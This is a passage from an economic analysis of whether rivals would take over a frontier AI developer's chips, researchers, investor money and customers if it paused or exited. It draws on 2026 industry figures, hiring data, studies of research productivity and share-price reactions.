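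Companies that already have land, power and supply contracts can expand faster. SpaceX's computing capacity rose from 0.6 to 1.7 gigawatts in the year to September 2026, according to Gulf News' *SpaceX revenue soars 161% in Q3*, while its quarterly capital spending rose from $6.9 billion to $19.6 billion. Much of that growth must have come from projects SpaceX began before its leases with Anthropic and Google. One company's rapid growth doesn't show that total supply can grow as quickly, because that company may be getting chips that others are waiting for.

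### Fewer orders, fewer factories

The delays that keep suppliers from expanding quickly also keep them from cutting back quickly. If D exits, chip makers will finish most of the chips they have started, and D's rivals can buy chips that D would have bought. Once suppliers cut back, total compute could end up lower than if D had stayed, even if rivals took over all of D's existing chips.

How much lower depends on D's share of new orders. Epoch's figures suggest that Anthropic's compute grew by about 1 million H100 equivalents in 2025, or 7% to 9% of the growth in the world's total. OpenAI accounted for another 10% to 13%. Losing either would noticeably reduce demand for chips but leave most of it in place. If Anthropic's exit reduced the world's compute by 9%, and the total still tripled each year, the total would reach any given level only about a month later.

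Individual suppliers could suffer much more. Business Today's *SpaceX's AI business gets a major boost from Anthropic* reports that one customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, provided 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. With all the computing capacity delivered, Anthropic's rent would be $9.3 billion a quarter, almost half of what SpaceX was then investing across all its businesses. If Anthropic left and no equally large tenant replaced it, SpaceX would have much less reason to build the next data centre.

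Suppliers would react differently if they had a queue of customers, because the next buyer would take D's place and chip makers would produce as much as before. Epoch reports that the price of renting AI chips rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, which suggests that such a queue existed. An exit during a shortage would therefore release chips to rivals without doing much to discourage new factories. Suppliers would be more likely to cancel projects if they already had unsold capacity when D left.

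Long contracts also delay the effect. Amazon and Google can count on Anthropic's minimum payments for years, as long as it can make them, so they might not immediately change what they build even if Anthropic stopped all its research. The capacity planned for 2028 to 2031 is easier to cut, because suppliers have more time to change their plans and Anthropic's payments depend on what they deliver.

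The balance may change as frontier developers grow. OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 15% to 20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch calculates that if the two started at 20% and grew a third faster than the total, they would have about 80% within five years. If one of them then left, chip makers would lose a huge part of their demand. Its rivals would also find it harder to expand by outbidding other users, because few would be left.

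### Measuring how supply responds

Knowing the supply elasticity of compute would help forecast all these effects, but it can't be calculated directly from the industry's growth. The world's AI compute roughly tripled in 2025. Dividing that 200% increase by a 30% rise in rental prices would give an elasticity of almost 7, which is far too high because companies had planned most of the increase before prices rose.

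An unexpected surge in demand offers a better test. Early in 2026, Anthropic's revenue and usage grew at an annualized rate of 80 times, when the company had planned for 10 times. A researcher could take forecasts of computing capacity made just before the surge and compare them with the capacity running 3, 12 and 24 months later. For each period, the researcher would divide the percentage by which capacity exceeded the forecast by the percentage by which rental prices exceeded earlier expectations to get an elasticity. If capacity after a year was 6% above the forecast and prices were 30% higher than expected, the one-year elasticity would be 0.2.

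That calculation should count only new capacity. Anthropic's lease of Colossus 1 gave the company another 300 megawatts within a month but added nothing to the world's total. Supply to a single developer can therefore respond strongly to price even when total supply hardly responds. To forecast the effect of a pause, one mainly needs to know how easily rivals can get chips from other users.

Rental prices should be compared for the same type of chip, or at least for the same amount of computing, under contracts of similar length. At the rates SpaceX agreed in mid-2026, Anthropic would pay about $5.30 per chip per hour and Google about $11.50. Google's chips may be newer, and Techzine's *Google to pay SpaceX $920M every month for xAI compute* notes that Google's contract also includes other processors, memory and components. A researcher who mixed the two deals might conclude that the price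 of compute had doubled within weeks.

Falling costs cause a different error, making it look as if suppliers produce more when the price falls. The hourly price of renting an H100 for a year fell from about $3 in 2023 to a little over $2 in 2024, while the amount of compute in use grew enormously. Supply was expanding for reasons other than the price, including new factories and better chips, and it grew faster than demand.

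Compute can become harder to get even if suppliers keep prices steady, because they may make customers wait 18 months instead of 12. Ignoring the longer wait would make supply look more responsive than it was. Capital spending gives an earlier signal than capacity, since companies pay for buildings and chips before they can use them, but it also rises when chips become more expensive. If each chip costs 30% more, a 50% increase in spending buys only about 15% more chips.

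Good news about AI can raise both demand for compute and suppliers' willingness to invest. Some of the extra building after Anthropic's surge may have come from a belief that AI would be more profitable everywhere, rather than from rental prices. D's exit might weaken that belief, especially if D said it was stopping because the technology was too dangerous. An elasticity measured during a boom would then understate how far suppliers would cut back. Suppliers might also respond more slowly to a fall in prices than to a rise, because a company that has already paid for a chip factory will usually keep it running as long as sales cover the running costs.

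## Researchers: would the staff move, and would they be as productive?

A rival that takes over D's chips still needs people who know what to run on them. D's researchers are the obvious recruits, but they can turn down an offer, start a company or leave the field.

### A small pool with a lot of movement

In August 2026, a British firm called Zeki Data counted 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten AI companies. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the count leaves out managers and interns, and may be too low because Zeki relied on public information. Only a fairly small group of researchers and engineers have trained frontier models, and the leading companies keep hiring them from one another.

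| Company | People hired for each one who left | Annual growth in research and engineering staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 22 (2025) | 152% |
| OpenAI | 5.7 (2025) | 97% |
| Meta | 3 (2025) | – |
| Google DeepMind | About 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 27% |

In 2023, DeepMind hired about 12 people for each one who left. Of those who left in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. The other 40% went elsewhere, and some started companies. Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, left with three senior colleagues to found Discovery Loop, and David Silver, who helped create the Go-playing program AlphaGo, raised $1.1 billion for Ineffable Intelligence. Many such start-ups concentrate on areas their founders think others have neglected, according to Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall* (2025). A researcher who joins one may therefore do little to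 advance frontier AI for some time.

Movement between developers is also lopsided. An analysis by the investment firm SignalFire found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way (Fortune, 2025). Between DeepMind and Anthropic, the ratio was almost 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favor. Anthropic had kept 80% of the people it hired over the previous two years, DeepMind 78% and OpenAI 67%.

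These flows make it harder to count what rivals would gain if D exited. Some of D's researchers would have joined A, B or C anyway, so their moves don't count as replacement. But D would also have recruited people from A, B and C, who would now stay where they are. If Anthropic closed, DeepMind could hire Anthropic's staff and would also keep some of the people it would otherwise have lost to Anthropic.

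### Meta's offers in 2025

In the summer of 2025, Meta began hiring for a new unit called Superintelligence Labs. OODA Loop reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, often made personal offers to people at OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and Apple. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Meta had offered some of his staff $100 million signing bonuses. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, replied that only a few candidates for senior posts had received offers close to that size.

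Automated counts of press reports give a rough idea of who accepted. Keenable's *OpenAI-to-Meta accounts for more than a third of identified frontier-lab moves* found 14 researchers who had gone to Meta from OpenAI since January 2025, and five from DeepMind. For almost the same period, Keenable's *Meta drained OpenAI in 2025* found 12 from OpenAI, including three hired together from its Zurich office. Keenable's *OpenAI and Meta account for half of the identified frontier-lab researcher moves* found only seven, and named three people who went from Meta to OpenAI in August 2025. All three counts probably miss many moves, because reporters mostly write about well-known researchers.

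Meta's hiring drive is good evidence that the best researchers are scarce, since a company wouldn't pay such sums for people who were easy to find. Even sharply higher pay couldn't produce more experienced frontier researchers within a few months, so Meta mostly took them from other developers. If D closed, its best-known researchers would probably have offers within days.

Meta's hiring drive is weaker evidence of how many of D's staff would accept offers. Amodei refused to match Meta's offers, saying this would be unfair to equally talented colleagues whom Meta hadn't approached, and said his employees were staying anyway. They could turn Meta down and keep their jobs, their colleagues and their shares in a growing company. D's researchers would have none of these after an exit, so more of them would move than Meta's experience suggests.

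### The threat to leave OpenAI together

Rivals might also hire a whole team at once. On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered to hire him and any colleagues who followed. Within three days, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to go to Microsoft unless the board resigned. Altman returned within the week and most of the board left, so the staff did not carry out the threat.

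More than 90% of OpenAI's staff were at least willing to say they would leave together. Microsoft could offer them jobs, chips and the leader they wanted, and it already had rights to much of OpenAI's technology. But signing a letter is easier than changing employer, and many employees signed to save OpenAI. They also had money at stake, because a planned sale of their shares depended on the company's survival.

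An exit for safety reasons would lack one of these conditions, because a chief executive who closed D over the danger of its work wouldn't lead the staff to a competitor. But a senior colleague who disagreed might, especially if an investor offered to fund the move. In June 2026, John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-prediction system AlphaFold, left DeepMind for Anthropic, and two fellow AlphaFold researchers soon followed him.

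If most of D's staff moved to a company that wasn't already a frontier developer, they would in effect recreate D under another name. The replacement rate could then approach 100% even if A, B and C hired nobody. Large companies have hired the core staff of several AI start-ups in much this way.

### Moving researchers and finding new ones

A researcher who moves from D to A preserves some of D's work but doesn't add to the number of researchers in the industry. That number grows only if higher pay draws in people from outside.

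In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, Goolsbee (1998) found that the supply of scientists and engineers in the United States responds weakly to pay. Most research spending goes on salaries, so when the government spent more, a significant part of the money simply raised the pay of people already in the field. Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of how much research government spending produces may be 30% to 50% too high.

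Between 1980 and 1984, during a military build-up, federal research spending rose by 11% as a share of the American economy. Goolsbee, cited in Romer's *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand* (2001), estimated that this raised physicists' pay by 6.2% and aeronautical engineers' pay by 5%. Companies without government contracts also had to pay more, which made their own research more expensive. A hiring drive like Meta's can raise the cost of research at universities and smaller AI companies in the same way.

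Later studies had similar results. *Do R&D tax incentives lead to higher wages for R&D workers?* (Lokshin and Mohnen, 2012) examined a Dutch scheme that covers part of companies' research wages. A 10% increase in the fraction covered raised researchers' pay by about 2% at first and 2.4% in the long run, so some of the subsidy went to the researchers.

Fernández-Villaverde, Yu and Zanetti (2025), in *Defensive Hiring and Creative Destruction*, estimated the supply elasticity directly, using American patents from 1970 to 2019. They used stock prices to value each field's patents and counted the inventors applying for them. When the value of a field's patents rose by 1%, the number of inventors rose by only 0.14%. The elasticity was 0.17 up to 1995 and 0.07 afterwards.

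With an elasticity of 0.14, the reward for research would have to almost double to attract 10% more researchers. To replace all of D's staff with newcomers, A, B and C would need a third more people, and the reward would have to rise almost eightfold. The eightfold figure isn't reliable, because the study's data didn't include increases that large, but newcomers clearly couldn't make up for D quickly. A developer that pauses and keeps its researchers therefore leaves its rivals with few ways to expand their own teams.

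The same low elasticity has the opposite effect if D closes and releases its staff. Researchers who stay in the field when pay rises or falls need new employers, much as a fixed stock of chips needs new users. Suppose that A, B and C are the only other employers in the field, and that they want 1% more researchers whenever pay falls by 1%. The method used earlier for chips then gives these results:

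| Supply elasticity of researchers | Fall in pay after D exits | Replacement rate for number of researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 24% | 93% |
| 0.14 | 22% | 86% |
| 0.5 | 17% | 63% |

The real rate is likely to be lower, because start-ups, universities and trading firms would hire some of D's staff. The patent estimates also cover all kinds of invention, and AI may draw people from neighbouring fields more easily than most. Software engineers and physicists can retrain faster than universities can produce new specialists. Romer shows that foreign students can respond strongly too. Between 1986 and 1995, the number of foreigners earning American doctorates in science and engineering doubled to 9,000 a year, while the number of citizens earning them rose from 8,000 to 10,000. But a doctorate takes years, so new students would not help A, B and C in the first year or two after D's exit.

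Hiring a researcher doesn't necessarily add to research. In Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues' model, an established company hires researchers partly to keep them from newcomers who might overtake it. If A hired D's team mainly to keep it from B, the staff figures would show full replacement even though much of the team's work was lost.

### What happens when a star is lost

Even if D's researchers all found jobs at A, B or C, they might achieve less there. The best evidence on how much a key researcher contributes to colleagues' work comes from scientists who died mid-career. Economists study deaths because, unlike resignations, they usually have nothing to do with how well the research is going.

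*Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) followed 5,267 co-authors of 112 eminent life scientists who died suddenly, and compared them with similar scientists whose eminent collaborators had survived. After the death, the co-authors' output, adjusted for journal quality, fell by 5% to 8%. The decline took three to four years to become statistically clear, and their output never recovered. It fell most among co-authors who worked on the same topics as the scientist who died, while that scientist's connections to funders made no clear difference, which suggests that the co-authors had lost a source of ideas.

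Other researchers can make up for the loss of a leading scientist, however. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin compared the narrow fields of 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 with similar fields whose leading scientist was still alive. After a death, papers in the field by the scientist's former collaborators fell by 20.7%, and papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. After five years, the increase fully offset the decline.

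The smaller percentage could outweigh the larger one because collaborators had written only about 11% of the papers. Overall, output in these fields rose by about 5%, though that estimate is imprecise. Much of the new work came from outsiders, who had apparently been reluctant to challenge the star. They built on different earlier research, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. These totals leave out the star's own papers, so the new work may not have replaced everything the star would have done.

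A biologist can enter a new field with a modest laboratory and a grant, but someone with a new idea for training frontier AI models needs a great many chips. Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to "big science", where a few large teams control very expensive equipment. If D's exit did open up neglected directions, people with compute at A, B and C would be best placed to pursue them.

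D's researchers would also still be alive, so if A hired them, they would bring their ideas with them, including some that D had never published. These unpublished ideas matter more as developers become more secretive. Nolan notes that in 2025 DeepMind introduced a six-month embargo on some papers to stop competitors from benefiting. A few of D's researchers could therefore make A's existing staff more productive, as well as doing their own work.

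But frontier teams work together far more closely than most co-authors in the 2008 study, who had last published with the star nine years earlier on average. If D's exit scattered a team among three rivals, its members might lose more than 5% to 8% of their output, and sooner.

### What could keep D's staff from rivals

A non-compete clause forbids someone who leaves a company from joining a competitor for a set time. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, voids almost all such clauses. English courts enforce reasonable ones, which affects DeepMind's staff in London. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, counts non-compete periods of 6 to 12 months among the reasons well-funded new AI companies still hire slowly.

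D's exit might free its staff even from valid non-compete clauses. English courts expect an employer to show a legitimate business interest in enforcing one, and D would find that harder once it had stopped competing. D could instead pay its researchers not to join rivals. At an illustrative $2 million each, paying 1,000 researchers for a year would cost $2 billion, which is less than one month's rent for the chips in Anthropic's SpaceXAI deal at full delivery. A rival could still outbid D for the few people it wanted most, but D could probably keep most of its researchers from rivals for far less money than it would take to withhold its chips.

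Trade-secret law restricts what employees can take to a new employer. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reports that more than 400 former Apple employees work at OpenAI, and that Apple is suing OpenAI for allegedly extracting confidential information from job candidates. D's researchers couldn't lawfully take its code to A, so they would have to learn A's systems and rebuild some of their tools. Axios also points out that research depends on trust and on teams that stay together for a long time.

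A researcher's productivity also depends on what the new employer wants. OpenAI's researchers have to apply for computing power, and those who didn't work on language models often got too little or none, according to people close to the company cited in The Irish Times' *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits*. Jerry Tworek, who had led work on reasoning models, left in January 2026 after the company's leaders refused him more staff and computing power for a different line of research. Someone who had pursued an unusual approach at D might have to give it up at A, and that work would be lost even though the person had moved.

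Some of D's staff would refuse to join a rival on principle, particularly if they had chosen D for its attitude to safety, but it is hard to say how many. Anthropic's high retention could reflect its staff's commitment to its mission, but it could also reflect their shares, which have risen enormously in value. Axios reports that Amodei has worried about recruits who come for the money. Some of OpenAI's staff care about safety too, and one such person, Andrea Vallone, left for Anthropic in early 2026. If Anthropic closed, people like her would have one fewer place to go.

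Researchers who refuse to join a rival may not be typical of D's staff. Suppose D has 200 safety researchers and 800 capabilities researchers, and half of the safety researchers and a tenth of the capabilities researchers refuse. Then 82% of all the researchers are willing to move, including 90% of those in capabilities but only 50% of those in safety. D's exit could therefore remove much of its safety research while rivals took over most of its capabilities work.

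### Research done by AI

Rivals that can't hire enough people may use AI instead. Developers' accounts from 2026 suggest that AI already does a growing share of their research work. Anthropic says Claude writes most of its code, and The Information reported in July that an OpenAI researcher considered GPT-5.6 better at AI research than most human interns. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* found that by October, OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents (AI systems that write and test software largely on their own), valued at the prices outside customers pay, was doubling roughly every month.

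The first two figures are self-reported and come from companies that sell the models. Epoch's figure measures how much the researchers use agents, not how much they achieve with them. Researchers may use agents for work that nobody would otherwise have thought worth doing.

Even if AI writes nearly all of a developer's code, the developer may still need more people to expand. Suppose an experiment takes 80 hours of agents' work and 20 hours of a researcher's. Running a fifth more experiments would still take a fifth more of researchers' time. Agents can make up for a shortage of researchers only if they can take over some of those 20 hours when researchers are scarce. If they cut the researcher's part to 15 hours, 3,000 researchers at A, B and C could run as many experiments as 4,000 did at all four developers.

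D would have used better agents too if it had stayed, so only the extra agents that rivals use because D left count as replacement. Agents need chips, so rivals could run more agents if they took over D's chips. That would partly make up for researchers who refused to move. If D paused and kept its chips, agents would help its rivals much less.

AI may also make researchers quicker to accept a rival's offer. Axios reports that some expect to be highly paid for only a few more years, because AI will do more of the work. Those researchers would be unlikely to spend a year waiting for a safer employer.

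### Estimating the rate from job histories

Job histories could turn these arguments into an estimate. Leaving newcomers and agents aside:

replacement rate for research staff = share of D's researchers who join rivals because of the exit × share of those hires that are additional × productivity compared with before

A hire isn't additional if the rival would otherwise have filled the job with someone equally good. The first-year rows below assume a 5% to 8% loss of productivity, a range taken from the study of co-authors. The 60% is the share of DeepMind's leavers who went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI. The other inputs are guesses.

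| Time and circumstances | Join rivals | Additional hires | Productivity | Replacement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three months after D's exit | 30% | 75% | 70% | 16% |
| One year, with many start-ups and refusals | 60% | 75% | 92% | 41% |
| One year, with teams moving together | 85% | 90% | 95% | 73% |

A rate between 40% and 70% after a year therefore seems plausible for an exit. For a pause in which D kept paying its staff, the rate would probably be close to zero. As with chips, the estimate covers only what D already has. If D's research staff had been growing as fast as Anthropic's, its existing researchers would have made up only 40% of its team a year later. Rivals would also have to hire the people D would have recruited, though they would face less competition for those people with D gone.

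Much of the data needed to answer these questions already exists. SignalFire (2025) tracks more than 650 million professionals and 80 million organisations, so a researcher could see where the staff of a company that closed were working 3, 12 and 24 months later. Normal turnover in earlier years would show how many would have moved anyway. Epoch AI keeps a daily archive of job postings at OpenAI and Anthropic, which could help show whether hires were additional to those a rival had already planned. A rival that took down its advertisements as D's staff arrived was probably using them to fill existing vacancies, while one that left its advertisements up was more likely to be expanding.

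Job postings are only a rough guide to hiring. Epoch AI warns that one listing may lead to ten hires or none. Companies publish staff numbers irregularly. Job titles such as "member of technical staff" don't show who works on frontier models, and people serving out a non-compete period may still appear to work for their old employer.

A headcount also gives a newly hired engineer the same weight as the architect of D's next model. An economist could weight each person by pay, but the highest offers are private and consist largely of shares. Those shares can double in value because investors like the employer, even if the researcher's work hasn't changed.

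## Funding and customers: would the money follow?

Rivals need money to rent D's chips and hire its researchers. Some could come from investors who would otherwise have funded D, and some from D's former customers, whose payments would help fund research at A, B and C.

### Money that investors would have given D

Frontier developers raised record sums in 2026. Moran (2026) reports in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* that SpaceX raised $85.7 billion from its stock market listing in June and Anthropic raised $81.3 billion from its own in November. Anthropic sold another $26 billion of shares privately to buyers including Nvidia, Alphabet, Microsoft and AMD, according to Mint's *Anthropic shares soar 21% in blockbuster debut*.

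Anthropic's outstanding shares were worth about $1.3 trillion when trading closed on the first day. An exit would release far less money than that. If D closed, its share price would collapse, and none of the value its shareholders lost would go to A, B or C. Only the cash D still held and the money it would have raised later could go elsewhere.

D's cash might not go back to investors either. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz) puts Anthropic's cash at $131 billion before its listing, which raised about $79 billion more. But the company has promised to buy at least $475 billion of cloud computing, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). If Anthropic closed, its suppliers could claim much of the cash before shareholders got any. One of those suppliers is Google, so some of the cash could go to the owner of a rival laboratory.

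The money D would have raised later can more easily go to other developers. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) repeats a Reuters report, based on two unnamed sources, that OpenAI hurried to secure investor commitments before Anthropic's listing. This suggests that the two companies were competing for some of the same money, and that OpenAI could raise more if Anthropic were gone.

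Some investors own parts of several developers. Amazon holds nearly 15% of Anthropic and Google about 13%, while Microsoft has invested in both Anthropic and OpenAI. When a dollar of profit moves from Anthropic to Google's DeepMind, Google loses about 13 cents and gains the whole dollar. Google would lose about $170 billion on paper if Anthropic's shares became worthless, but it would still have a strong reason to win Anthropic's customers. Microsoft would gain less from a customer who moved between Anthropic and OpenAI, because it owns part of both.

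These investors probably couldn't prevent an exit. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company's "strategic business partners" mainly hold non-voting shares, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can choose a majority of the board.

### Rich parents and new funding rounds

Google and Meta can pay for frontier research from their advertising profits. OpenAI and Anthropic depend more on investors. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026, and Mint reports that Goldman Sachs analysts don't expect it to generate spare cash over a full year until 2030.

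Suppose developer A has a profitable parent company, while developers B, C and D each plan to raise $50 billion next year. D exits, and investors offer B and C $30 billion of the $50 billion D would have raised. D's exit may also make investors less willing to provide the $100 billion that B and C had together planned to raise.

| Fall in B and C's planned fundraising | Net change in their funding | Replacement rate for funding |
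|---|---|---|
| None | +$30 billion | 60% |
| 20% | +$10 billion | 20% |
| 30% | 0 | 0% |
| 50% | −$20 billion | −40% |

A doesn't need the $30 billion, and a panic among investors wouldn't stop its research. But a rich parent company can also gain by spending less. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, argues that if AI progress slowed, the big cloud companies could stop building data centres and collect the profits from the ones they already had. He compares this with Amazon's decision to build fewer warehouses after the pandemic, which greatly increased its spare cash (Roytburg, 2026, *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here*).

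Existing commitments limit both effects at first. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that the capital already behind AI "bets on speed" and will keep companies from slowing down. This fits D's situation well, since D needs growing sales to pay for the capacity it has ordered. But money that A, B and C had committed before D's exit doesn't count as replacement.

### What share prices can reveal

If A's shares rise when D announces a pause, investors probably expect A to profit from it. Chip makers' share prices help show whether investors also expect A to build more.

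| Rivals' shares | Chip makers' shares | What investors may expect |
|---|---|---|
| Rise | Steady or rise | Rivals take D's customers and keep building |
| Rise | Fall | Rivals profit, but the industry builds less |
| Fall | Fall | The whole field becomes less profitable |

Share prices on 14 September 2026 fitted the middle row. Two days earlier, Amodei had called for a slowdown across the industry, and the heads of OpenAI and xAI had agreed with him. By late Monday morning in New York, an index of chip makers' shares had fallen almost 6%, while Alphabet had risen almost 2%, Microsoft 1.6% and Meta 1.4%. Luria's argument that companies would build less explains both movements. Another analyst, Dan Ives, thought Meta and others could use the time to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic. Either account would explain the rise in Meta's shares, but the fall in chip makers' shares fits Luria's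 better.

Other news makes even that reading uncertain. Roytburg notes that oil had risen above $108 a barrel and that the yield on ten-year American government bonds had touched 5%. Los Angeles Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026) reports an 11% fall in the shares of SoftBank, one of OpenAI's largest investors, but OpenAI had also ruled out a stock market listing that year, which may have contributed to the fall. Amodei also wanted everyone to slow down, so the day's prices can't show what investors would expect if only one developer stopped.

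OpenAI's training pause later that month was a closer test of this. Stephan and Kurschat (2026), in *KI-Euphorie bekommt Dämpfer*, report that before the American market opened, Meta fell 3.2%, AMD 2.7% and Intel 3.9%. If investors had mainly expected Meta to take OpenAI's customers, Meta should have done better than the chip makers. There was other news this time too, including a report that China might let its companies buy a new Nvidia chip.

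Economists try to remove such noise by subtracting the change they would expect given the wider market's movement. Suppose A's shares normally fall 0.8% when AI shares as a whole fall 1%. On the day D pauses, AI shares fall 5% and A's fall 2%. That is two percentage points better than the expected 4% fall, so investors probably think A will gain from D's pause. But the calculation leaves out the 5% fall itself, which could include the pause's largest effect if investors concluded that the whole field would slow down.

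Some or all of that 5% could also be unrelated to D. *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the S&P 500 index of large American companies fell 4.4% in early November 2026 after voters backed limits on data centres. If a developer had announced a pause that day, an analyst could easily have blamed the pause for the fall. Prices from the few minutes around an announcement would exclude most unrelated news, but Amodei published his September essay on a Saturday, when markets were closed.

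Bond prices would show more directly whether rivals could still borrow. If lenders charged C one percentage point more interest after D's exit, borrowing $20 billion would cost C another $200 million a year. For a developer without traded shares or bonds, an analyst could use those of a major investor. SoftBank, which has put $30 billion into OpenAI, recently sold $11.1 billion of high-yield bonds, according to Asianet Newsable's *Stocktwits AI Roundup*. But SoftBank has many other investments, so its bonds would be only a rough guide.

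### Would confidence spread or collapse?

Bad news about one developer can affect the whole industry. In October 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was around $50 billion, not the $70 billion previously indicated. Asianet Newsable reports that Nvidia's shares fell 2.9% that day, AMD's 3.9% and Micron's 4.8%, while the Nasdaq Composite fell 1.3%. Investors evidently didn't expect other developers to buy all the chips OpenAI could no longer afford.

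The Paypers reports that prospective buyers valued Anthropic at $1.4 trillion to $1.5 trillion after a briefing on its finances, but discussed $1.2 trillion to $1.3 trillion after the November fall in share prices. The shares then sold well, but the lower valuations suggest that a general loss of confidence could make fundraising harder even for a developer whose own business hadn't changed.

D's reason for leaving would affect how investors responded. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Sanders argue that the best models are nearly interchangeable, lose their value within months and face free competitors. If D closed because these conditions kept it from making money, investors would doubt A, B and C as well. If D closed a profitable business for safety reasons, investors might see an opportunity for its rivals, unless they expected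 governments to intervene.

A promise to go more slowly doesn't necessarily drive investors away. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" over training and releasing models, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The shares closed 17% above their offer price. Investors may have liked the promise, ignored it or doubted that Anthropic would slow down much. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic would admit outside evaluators on its own but would slow down only together with the rest of the industry. If investors keep funding a developer that slows down, its rivals gain little extra money.

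### Where D's customers would go

The diversion ratio from D to A is the share of D's lost customers who move to A. Suppose D loses 100 customers of equal size. A gains 40 of them, B 25 and C 15, and the other 20 stop buying. The diversion ratios are 40%, 25% and 15%. If those who switch spend as much as before, the replacement rate for sales is the sum of these ratios, 80%.

The simplest way to predict diversion ratios is to divide D's customers among its rivals by market share. If A, B and C were equally large, each would gain a third of those who switched. This method ignores people's tendency to choose something similar to what they have lost. In *Demand Estimation with Text and Image Data* (2025), participants chose a book and then chose again without it. A statistical model predicted the second choices better when it used the books' images, partly because the images contain clues to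 genre. Programmers who lost D's model would probably choose the rival that was best at programming, even if another was larger.

*Demand for LLMs* looked at how customers on OpenRouter switched between models after three launches in early 2025. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of its previous model fell, but use of competing models did not obviously fall. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained many users without clearly taking them from the rivals in the study. Demand for each new model jumped at first, then levelled off within a few weeks.

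These launches don't show what share of a developer's customers would move to each rival if it left the market. Customers who ignore a rival's new model while Claude is available may still choose that rival if Claude disappears. The study also covered a small and unusual part of the market. OpenRouter's customers were spending just over $200,000 a day by April 2025, and the study excluded people using ChatGPT directly.

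The same study found that popular programming and chat apps use several companies' models at once. An app that already uses A alongside D can send A more work the day D closes. Most of Anthropic's business customers could leave quickly too. Kahn reports that about 80% of the company's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that paid by usage, and that contracts let customers cut their use or leave with little or no notice.

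Price changes and outages could give better estimates. OpenAI says its price cuts increased use of its cheaper models, but that doesn't show how many users came from rivals. During an outage, a researcher could count how many of D's usual requests went to each rival. An hour-long outage would mostly show which backup models customers' software was already set to use, while one lasting several days would show more about customers' second choices.

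According to Mowshowitz, in the third quarter of 2026 users disliked several of Anthropic's models and were impressed by OpenAI's Astra. Yet Anthropic's revenue grew by about 45% from the previous quarter. In a market growing this quickly, a developer's sales can rise even as it loses customers to rivals.

D would lose customers more slowly if it paused than if it exited, because it could keep selling its current models. Joel Brookhart, an analyst at SemiAnalysis, told the Los Angeles Times that an industry-wide pause would not cause a "material slowdown" in growth. If D paused alone, it would probably lose more customers.

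### When suppliers withdrew

OpenAI never officially offered its models in China, but many Chinese developers connected their software to them anyway. In June 2024, OpenAI told these developers that it would block their access from 9 July. Within days, Alibaba, Baidu and Zhipu AI competed for these customers by offering free use of their own models and help with switching. Microsoft continued to sell access to OpenAI's models to eligible businesses in China, so some customers could keep using the same models. These events don't show how much extra research the new sales paid for.

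The Defense Department also found another supplier quickly when it clashed with Anthropic over military use. Moran reports that in February 2026, Anthropic refused to let its models be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The government told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and within hours OpenAI announced an agreement to supply models for the department's classified systems. Anthropic's contract had been worth up to $200 million, about 1% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, so losing it would hardly have reduced the company's research budget.

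In its dispute with Cursor, a programming tool, OpenAI never fully withdrew its models. After SpaceX bought Cursor in August 2026, OpenAI said it didn't trust the new owner to follow its terms and would end access on 12 November. OpenAI's models handled only about 5% of Cursor's traffic. Anthropic promised more computing power for Claude in Cursor, and Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Ends Cursor Partnership Over SpaceX Buyout* predicted that the tool would also rely more on Grok. But International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models* explains that users could still have reached OpenAI's models with their own accounts or through Microsoft's and Amazon's cloud services.

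On 12 November, OpenAI extended the deadline. On 2 December, it announced a new agreement giving Cursor, by then renamed Grok Build, access to OpenAI's latest models, including Astra. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* relays TechCrunch's suggestion that OpenAI wanted more revenue before a stock market listing, though neither company has confirmed this. The case shows that a supplier may reverse a withdrawal it has announced, but not who would have replaced OpenAI.

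However, OpenAI had also said in August that it would not give Cursor any new models. If it kept to this until December, some programmers went without OpenAI's newest models for about three months. Cursor's usage records could show whether these programmers chose Claude or Grok, or stayed with OpenAI's older models.

### How much research the sales would pay for

In all these disputes, the supplier kept its chips and researchers and continued its research, so rivals could replace every lost sale without replacing any frontier research. If D exits, however, its research stops, and its former customers' money could pay for some of the same work elsewhere.

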